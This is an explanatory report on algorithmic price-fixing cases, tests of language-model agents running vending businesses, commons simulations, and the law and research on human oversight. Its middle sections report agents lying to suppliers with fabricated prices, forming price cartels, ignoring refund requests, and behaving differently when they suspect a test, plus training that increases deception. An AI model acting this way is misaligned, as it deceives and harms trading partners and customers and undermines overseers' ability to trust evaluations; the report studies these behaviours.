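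At this stage, a court has to treat the guests' allegations as true, and the Third Circuit says it has drawn no conclusion about how Cendyn's software works. The two complaints describe the same product differently, and no court has yet established which is right. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, think the rulings may conflict, which would make Supreme Court review more likely. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees an emerging consensus that the outcome of these cases depends on whether the software pools competitors' private data. Holland & Knight's reading seems better, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the Atlantic City guests won on.

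### Nine recommendations in ten

Nobody disputes that the hotels could reject Cendyn's prices, but according to the Atlantic City complaint they charged the recommended price 90 per cent of the time. That figure comes from Cendyn's marketing, where the company had reason to choose a flattering number. The Ninth Circuit notes that the record does not show how often the Las Vegas hotels accepted the recommendations.

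Rejecting a price took some effort, because the software could upload its recommendations straight into a hotel's booking system and only staff with "override permissions" could change them. The Atlantic City guests also allege that Cendyn told hotels to use overrides only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored each hotel on how often it departed from the recommendations.

The courts drew different conclusions from the hotels' 90 per cent compliance with the software's advice. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a hotel might follow the advice because it trusted the software or found it convenient. The Third Circuit thought the figure supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to follow the software, though a claim like this might fail if they had routinely charged other prices. Both courts accept that hotels that have agreed to fix prices can't defend themselves by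 saying they had the final say, because such an agreement is illegal even if the parties sometimes break it.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much control managers had. A manager who studies every recommendation and agrees with nine in ten has the same rate as one who accepts nine in ten without looking. It would help to know how long managers spent on each price, when they changed the recommendation, and whether they usually raised or lowered it.

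The acceptance rate also does not show how much the software affects prices. Suppose the software recommends rates $20 above what hotels would charge independently. If managers accept 90 per cent of the recommendations and return the rest to the independent rate, guests pay $18 more on average. If managers instead take $5 off every recommendation, the acceptance rate is zero, but guests still pay $15 more. US antitrust agencies have similarly argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices even if their final prices differ, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) explains. There is a precedent from 1960, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list. No dealer had to follow the list, but the court upheld the conviction because the dealers had agreed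 to use it as a starting point.

More careful managers might not have helped the guests. A hotel's revenue manager judges a recommended price by whether it serves the hotel's goal of making a profit. If rivals are charging $200, a diligent manager has good reason to approve $200. The manager can catch a room priced at $2 by mistake, but has no duty to notice that prices across the city are too high. In the flash crash and at Citigroup, firms and the public both wanted the error stopped, whereas a hotel manager who can override the software may benefit from high prices that harm the public. A later section covers experiments on how well people oversee automated decisions when they do want to correct them.

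### New state laws

Several states have legislated without waiting for the courts. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' public or private data to recommend or influence prices. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or supplies one from coercing another business into adopting its recommended price. Pressure on staff who override a recommendation could therefore become a legal issue in itself, although the courts will have to decide how much pressure amounts to coercion.

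AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law. A complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The Las Vegas guests failed to meet a similar requirement in federal court.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It covers software that collects prices, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such advice breaks the law, whether the data were public or private. Connecticut's ban, passed in November 2025, also applies only to housing, but it targets software that uses competitors' non-public data.

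Federal officials still rely on the Sherman Act. According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, advised companies in September 2026 to "know what data go in" to their pricing tools and where the results go. He added that the Atlantic City ruling came at an early stage of a private lawsuit, whereas prosecutors in a criminal case must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

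All these rules depend on competitors sharing something, such as an agreement, a supplier or a pool of data. Calvano's two programs shared none of these. If two landlords each bought a different program, and both programs learned from advertised rents that price cuts are unprofitable, tenants would pay more, probably without anyone breaking the law.

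## Language-model agents told to make money or share a resource

Calvano's pricing programs could only choose one of 15 prices, whereas a language model can write any text. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as email, web search and a bank account, giving it an instruction in ordinary words, and letting it act, read the result and act again. Nobody lists the possible actions beforehand, so an agent told to make money can haggle with a supplier, but it can also invent a lower quote from a rival.

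The agent may also keep to limits that nobody stated. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful and honest, so it may refuse to fix prices even if its instructions never mention price-fixing. The fishing agents had no such training, and they spared the predator only because their designers had included it in the reward.

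An instruction to maximise something also exerts less optimisation pressure than a reward. How strongly the instruction affects a model's behaviour depends on the model's earlier training. The pressure becomes much stronger if researchers then retrain the model on whatever scored well.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in business, runs the best-known experiment on agents told to make money. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine.

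1. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and places orders.
2. Goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets prices.
3. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
4. The agent pays $2 a day for the site. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

Some suppliers overcharge or change the offer after a deal. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers close, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

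The instructions give the agent a "primary goal" of maximising profits and its bank balance, and say it will be judged "solely" on its balance at the end of the year. These sentences do not tell the agent to lie, and "primary" leaves room for other aims, but those aims would not count towards its score. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds "At All Costs" to its headline, which is stronger than the published wording.

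The final balance is an imperfect proxy even for the owner's goal of having a good business, because it excludes unsold stock and the goodwill of customers and suppliers. An agent that knows the year is ending can raise its score by using up both.

In the first version of the test, the agents' failures mostly came from confusion. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get its goods into the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent out notices that the business was closing, and later emailed to protest fees charged after the closure.

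Newer models run the business competently. The table combines average balances and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The GPT models come from OpenAI, the Claude models from Anthropic and Grok from xAI. The cartels formed in a separate "arena" version, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and each is scored on its own balance.

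| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds |
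| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Simple programs can also beat language models at parts of the work. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money, and four of them did worse than a fixed rule for controlling stock.

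### Lies, refunds and cartels

Language models often get figures wrong by accident, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met this definition several times. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and gave the results to a new supplier as the real prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost of each can by about a quarter.

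Human buyers also bluff, but fabricating a price list goes further than most haggling. The simulated supplier had no obvious way to check the claim, whereas a real one could ask to see an invoice or stop dealing with a customer who had deceived it before. Lying was therefore probably more profitable in the simulation than it would be in a real market.

Refusing refunds seems to gain much less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If the second figure also covers six games, it is about $109 a game, or roughly 1 per cent of what GPT-5.6 Sol earned in a year on its own. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Refunds are a clear case of the omitted feature in Zhuang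 and Hadfield-Menell's model, since paying them uses up the money that the score measures.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but did not pay. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* quotes the model's explanation that "every dollar matters". In the arena, Opus 4.6 also colluded with a rival to fix the price of bottled water, which rose to $3, and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers.

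GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the table and did not lie, so a high score does not require misconduct. But comparing different models cannot show whether honesty reduces earnings, because GPT-6 Astra may be better at business and might have earned even more by lying. A better test would be to run one model many times, with and without an explicit ban on lying, and compare the balances.

Conduct has not improved steadily from one Claude model to the next, so good conduct by one model is weak evidence that its successor will behave well. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and did not repeat their deceptive behaviour, but also made less money. The next month, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for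 stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 then colluded in every arena game, and Opus 5.5 in none.

Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which is the best evidence here that something other than the score limited a model's behaviour. But the same model freely deceived suppliers. Perhaps its training text contains far more descriptions of price-fixing as a crime than condemnations of false quotes in negotiations. An owner could not have predicted this pattern from the instruction, which was the same for every model.

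### Agents that suspect a test

A model's behaviour in a simulation is a poor guide to its behaviour in a real shop if the model can tell that it is in a simulation. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, on a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test. The model recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and suspected that its trading partners were fake.

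The agent's suspicions were partly right, since the test's public description mentions dishonest suppliers, closures and refund demands. But it traded timidly. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than usual because it believes it is being watched, or it may see no harm in lying to a supplier it believes is fictional. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and the closely related Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

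### Project Vend

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had already put a Claude model in charge of a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, much like those in the simulation, were to generate profits by stocking popular products. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

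The shop lost money because the agent agreed too readily to requests. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but soon began offering them again. It bought metal cubes at the request of staff who found them amusing, then sold them at a loss. It also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

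This is the opposite of refusing every refund, although the instruction was similar. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had trained the model to be helpful to whoever was writing to it, and in the shop that was usually a customer asking for something. The staff pressed it with one argument after another, and any argument that worked once could work again. The models were also of different generations, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of real customers.

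The second phase introduced newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager, and the shop's finances improved. It is unclear which change helped most. IntuitionLabs, which reviewed the project, supports further testing of tools, procedures and the division of roles before anyone uses autonomous agents where mistakes have serious consequences.

The improvement did not carry over to a tougher setting. In December 2025 Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers of a similar kiosk, which also had a second agent acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agent running the kiosk started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock. In September 2026 Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news account of another Andon Labs shop, which had no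 customers, sold nothing useful and was quickly losing money. By then the leading models were making thousands of dollars in the simulation.

The simulated profits are therefore weak evidence that an agent can run a real shop, because simulated customers follow a formula, while real ones may stay away or try to take advantage of the agent. The evidence of dishonesty is somewhat stronger. It shows that a model can find these tactics and will use them in at least some conditions, but not how often it would use them with real suppliers. Close observation of real shops is possible while there are few of them. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network was small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand.

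### Training on what wins

The vending agents received an instruction and a score, but the score did not change the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) went further by training models on their own successes. Moloch is a demanding god, commonly used as an image of competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

The experiments used fairly small open models in three settings: advertising a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about the news. The procedure was roughly the same in each.

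1. The model received source material, such as a product description, and wrote several competing messages about it.
2. A second language model played an audience of people with different backgrounds and chose the messages it preferred.
3. El and Zou trained the first model on the winning messages. In one version they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.
4. They compared the trained model with the original, both for its success with the audience and for harmful content.

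They measured deception by having another language model compare each message with its source material. For example, an advertisement that promised solid oak would count as misrepresentation if the product description did not mention the material.

| Setting | Gain on the proxy | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
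| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting level. A rise of 188.6 per cent nearly triples the rate of disinformation, but if 1 post in 100 contained disinformation before training, fewer than 3 in 100 would contain it afterwards. The categories also differ in seriousness, since populist rhetoric may be unwelcome without being false.

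El and Zou's prompts explicitly told the models to stay truthful, but deception rose anyway. Training rewarded only the audience's choice, so whenever a small exaggeration won, similar exaggerations became more likely. This extends the vending results, where nobody had clearly ruled out lying. A developer who wants to keep a model honest while training it for sales probably has to score honesty too.

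The main weakness is that the simulated buyers only read the advertisement. Real buyers can return a disappointing product and warn others, which would make some false claims unprofitable. The simulated buyers may also have tastes peculiar to language models, so the effects may not be the same size in people. But the mechanism requires only an audience that sometimes prefers a false message and cannot check it, which is often true of human audiences.

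### Sharing a lake

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) tests whether language models can share a resource. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each agent's own goals as taking as much as it can and surviving, and the group's goal as keeping the resource going. The agents are not told to ignore the group, and they can discuss what to do next after each harvest.

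In the fishing version the lake holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month the agents take a total of H tonnes from a stock of S, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit. The stock stays the same if

2(S − H) = S, so H = S/2.

Five agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each from a full lake every month. Suppose each takes 12 instead. The stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents take the remaining 40 tonnes, 8 each. Each agent has then caught 32 tonnes, but would have caught 120 over a year by taking 10 a month.

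In 2024, only the largest and most powerful language models ever managed to share a resource sustainably, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was a key to success.

The agents may have failed because they did not work out the consequences, rather than because they put their own catch first. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This addition, which they called universalisation, helped. The reproducibility study found that large models could cooperate with or without the sentence, but smaller ones failed without it. This suggests that poor forecasting explained much of the overfishing, at least in the smaller models.

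The mackerel states receive the equivalent of that sentence from ICES every year, but they have kept taking more than it advises. Their negotiators answer to fishing companies and voters, whereas all five GovSim agents run on the same model and have no constituents to satisfy. GovSim can show that a model understands a simple commons and can keep an agreement about it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if rival companies each sent an agent instructed to protect the company's own share. More recent experiments add institutions such as elected leaders and penalties, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim to agents that govern themselves through executable rules.

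*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that models usually protect living things when the dilemma is obvious, but that the same model may destroy an ecosystem when it has to meet a quota, is threatened with decommissioning, or is told to treat one metric as its only objective. If so, a model's good answers to questions about nature would be weak evidence of how it would manage a fishery with a catch target.

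### Maximising when told to hold steady

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues looked for the reverse problem in BioBlue, a 2025 set of tests of whether a language model would start maximising when its task was to keep something at the right level. An animal, for example, needs enough food but comes to harm if it eats too much. In some tests the model had to hold such a quantity near a target over many steps. In others it had to meet several needs at once, harvest a renewable resource, or balance objectives where more was always better but neglecting any one led to a worse result.

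The models generally understood the task and often began well. In some runs they later increased a quantity far beyond its target, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest, and they rarely recovered. These failures were most common with several objectives. Nobody had told the models to ignore other aims, so their instructions cannot explain the behaviour, though they might in Vending-Bench.

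One possible explanation is that a language model tends to continue patterns in the preceding text. After many similar steps, that text consists largely of the model's own earlier actions, so the model may extend a run of small increases. The failure would then be a kind of drift rather than a settled preference for more. It would still be a problem for a manager, because a short trial would not reveal it.

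BioBlue's tests are simple and repetitive, giving the model only a few numbers at each step. A deployed agent would usually receive more varied information, which might interrupt the drift. The models tested are also old now, and the newer vending agents stay coherent for a whole simulated year, which is some reason to expect better results today. But Vending-Bench always rewards having more money, so it cannot test whether the same agent would stop once it had enough.

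## Human oversight in law and in experiments

An owner who fears an agent will keep maximising after it has enough can appoint a person to stop it. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can monitor, override or stop an automated decision. It takes three main forms. Under approval, a person accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect, as hotel managers do with recommended room rates. Under monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in, as staff at trading firms do. Under periodic review, a committee or regulator examines the system's record at intervals and can change or suspend the system, as the tuna commission can in exceptional circumstances.

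Approval offers the most chances to catch a single bad decision but leaves little time for each one. Someone who has to approve 200 prices in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes per price. A person monitoring the system depends on what the alerts show, and may stop expecting a real fault after months without one. Periodic review usually comes too late to correct any single decision, but reviewers see many outcomes together, so they have the best chance of noticing that a proxy has drifted from its goal.

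### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed legal duties on oversight. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk and fall mainly on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, first requires that a high-risk system be designed with an interface and other features that let people oversee it effectively while it is in use.

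The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do five things:

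1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, faults and unexpected results.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, and so of their own tendency to over-rely on the output.
3. Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools and methods are available.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
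5. Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

A further rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

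These duties describe what an overseer must be able to do, but they set no minimum for how many errors the overseer should catch. A provider can install a working stop button that nobody has a good reason, or enough information, to press. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, which helps but still doesn't regulate the results of their oversight.

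The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce because it concerns awareness. Employees can pass a course on over-reliance and still rely too much on the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers deals poorly with causes in the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider can design a clear warning but cannot prevent a deployer from giving its staff 700 warnings to read. Laux and Ruschemeier also want technical standards to refer to current research on the bias.

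The European standards bodies missed deadlines for such standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay is one reason why the oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. Systems already on the market before the duties apply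 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

### What the high-risk list leaves out

Outside regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. The annex has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading covers only the uses listed under it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list exhaustive, and only a formal amendment by the Commission, called a delegated act, can change it.

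The annex has no entry for setting fishing quotas, forecasting deforestation, executing trades or recommending rents, so Article 14 appears to cover none of the main algorithms in the preceding sections. It does cover some systems that work alongside them.

| Kind of algorithm | Position under Annex III | Nearest use that the list does cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas | Not listed | None |
| Carbon baselines | Not listed | None |
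| Trade execution | Not listed | Credit scoring for an ordinary loan |
| Rent and room-rate recommendations | Not listed | Credit scoring of a person who wants to rent a home |
| Shop-running agents | Not listed | Screening job applicants or managing staff |

Simple formulas may fall outside the Act. Its definition of an AI system requires some capacity to infer outputs from inputs, and is not meant to include rules that people have written out in full. A trained fishing agent would probably meet this definition, but a harvest control rule with two thresholds and a straight line between them probably would not.

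In its draft guidelines, the Commission also interprets some of the listed uses narrowly. AI for roads, water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm. It expressly excludes tools that only optimise cost or efficiency. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is therefore high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not.

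A program that scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage or a flat is high-risk. A separate program that only sets the price, even one that uses the credit score, is high-risk only if the two form one integrated system. The exception is life and health insurance, where the annex lists pricing as high-risk.

This pattern follows from the Act's purpose. Most entries in Annex III concern decisions about identifiable people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. An inflated carbon baseline or a rent that is $25 too high harms many people slightly, and an overfished stock harms people who may not yet be fishing. Even if Annex III listed these algorithms, Article 14 would direct their overseers to look for threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a steady rise in rents across a city would not obviously count as one.

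Under the draft guidelines, companies cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a person to the process. A system's intended use determines its class, and human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. The guidelines give the example of a program that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud. A case handler investigates each flagged claim, but the program is still high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The person's role affects the classification only where it helps to show that the program does a narrow or preparatory task, such as translating an application. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

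### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under the EU's older data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adding a person to an automated decision can change its legal position. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

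The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process, however little that person does. European courts have limited this loophole in two ways.

A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the company that calculated the score was not the one that decided on the loan.

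In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers more directly, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the closures. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. Under this reasoning, a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just that it had them.

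People also need to understand a decision in order to contest it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. With such explanations, affected people can also act as overseers, and they have a strong motive to find errors in their own cases.

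Article 22 seldom applies to the algorithms in the table, because it protects people whose personal data a company processes. It does not protect cod, for example. Refusing a tenant on the basis of a score is a decision about an individual, but a rent that applies to every flat with the same floor plan is much less likely to be one.

### Green's review of oversight policies

In 2022 Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, tested the assumption behind such laws. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 policies from several countries. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that they be involved in a "meaningful" way, for example by understanding how the algorithm works.

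Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They find it hard to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often accept its wrong advice. When they override it, they frequently replace correct advice with their own errors or biases. Explanations do not reliably help, and some make people trust bad advice more.

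He also thinks the policies do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. These officials rarely chose the algorithm and may have lacked the time and information to correct it. This objection depends on the first, because relying on overseers would be reasonable if they caught most errors.

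### When people and algorithms work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest measurement of how well people and algorithms decide together. It is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. The experiments yielded 370 results on tasks that ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

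To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is small, and 0.5 is medium. Every row of the table except the second compares the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Comparison | Effect of combining (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
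| All experiments, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The loss occurred in tasks where people chose between options, which is what most overseers do. Creative tasks showed a gain that was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the results for creative tasks and decisions was significant.

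In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. When people made the final decision with the AI's advice, they were right 69 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

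A little algebra shows why an accurate algorithm is hard to oversee. Suppose that it is right in a share a of cases. The overseer corrects a share d of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. Accuracy with the overseer is then

a + (1 − a)d − af,

so the overseer improves accuracy only if

d/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side grows quickly as the algorithm improves, because the overseer has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The figures in the table are for an overseer who fixes half of all errors.

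| Algorithm's accuracy | Share of correct outputs the overseer can overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 73% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

In the bird experiment, people raised accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Few people overseeing a highly accurate system are likely to spot errors this well, and they get little practice because errors are rare.

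This calculation counts every error equally, but overseers should sometimes give more weight to some errors than to others. Stopping one mistaken sale of $444 billion would justify delaying many ordinary orders. Accuracy is itself a proxy for what the organisation wants, so an overseer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. The experiments seldom measured this benefit.

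The experiments have other limits. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results concern approval and have little bearing on monitoring or periodic review. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones outperform people on more tasks, and if the pattern holds, combining people and AI would cause losses more often.

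Explaining the AI's output and stating its confidence, two features that designers commonly add, made no significant difference. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on tools for interpreting the output. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend dividing the work beforehand, so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments had tried this. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero.

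### Automation bias

Some of the losses come from people wrongly overruling the AI, and some from wrongly accepting its output. Two experiments from 2025 examined wrongful acceptance in detail.

Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 participants to check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. In a randomly chosen group, anyone who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to supply the right answer. This small amount of extra work made them engage less with the task and accept more wrong suggestions, which suggests that rules like RealPage's alleged demand for a business reason could affect what managers approve. Attitudes to AI mattered even more than the design of the task, with sceptical participants finding more of the errors than those who liked AI.

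Training does not seem to remove the problem. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered advice. The trial was small and had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. But the doctors were the kind of trained, aware overseers that Article 14 describes, and they still missed many of the planted errors.

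Long use of an algorithm may also weaken the skills needed to check it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. If the AI was the cause, an overseer who begins in the favourable row of Vaccaro's table could move to the unfavourable one after using an algorithm for long enough.

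### Referrals that tell the reviewer nothing

In many designs, the algorithm handles routine cases and refers the difficult ones to a person, who can then spend more time on each. This works only if the person can see from the referral what is wrong.

Two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), tested such referrals in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, invented banking cases such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case had a risk score, up to five regulatory warnings and a measure of how complete the file was. The model also received the bank's policy in ordinary language. It could approve the case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it for further review, and it had to give reasons.

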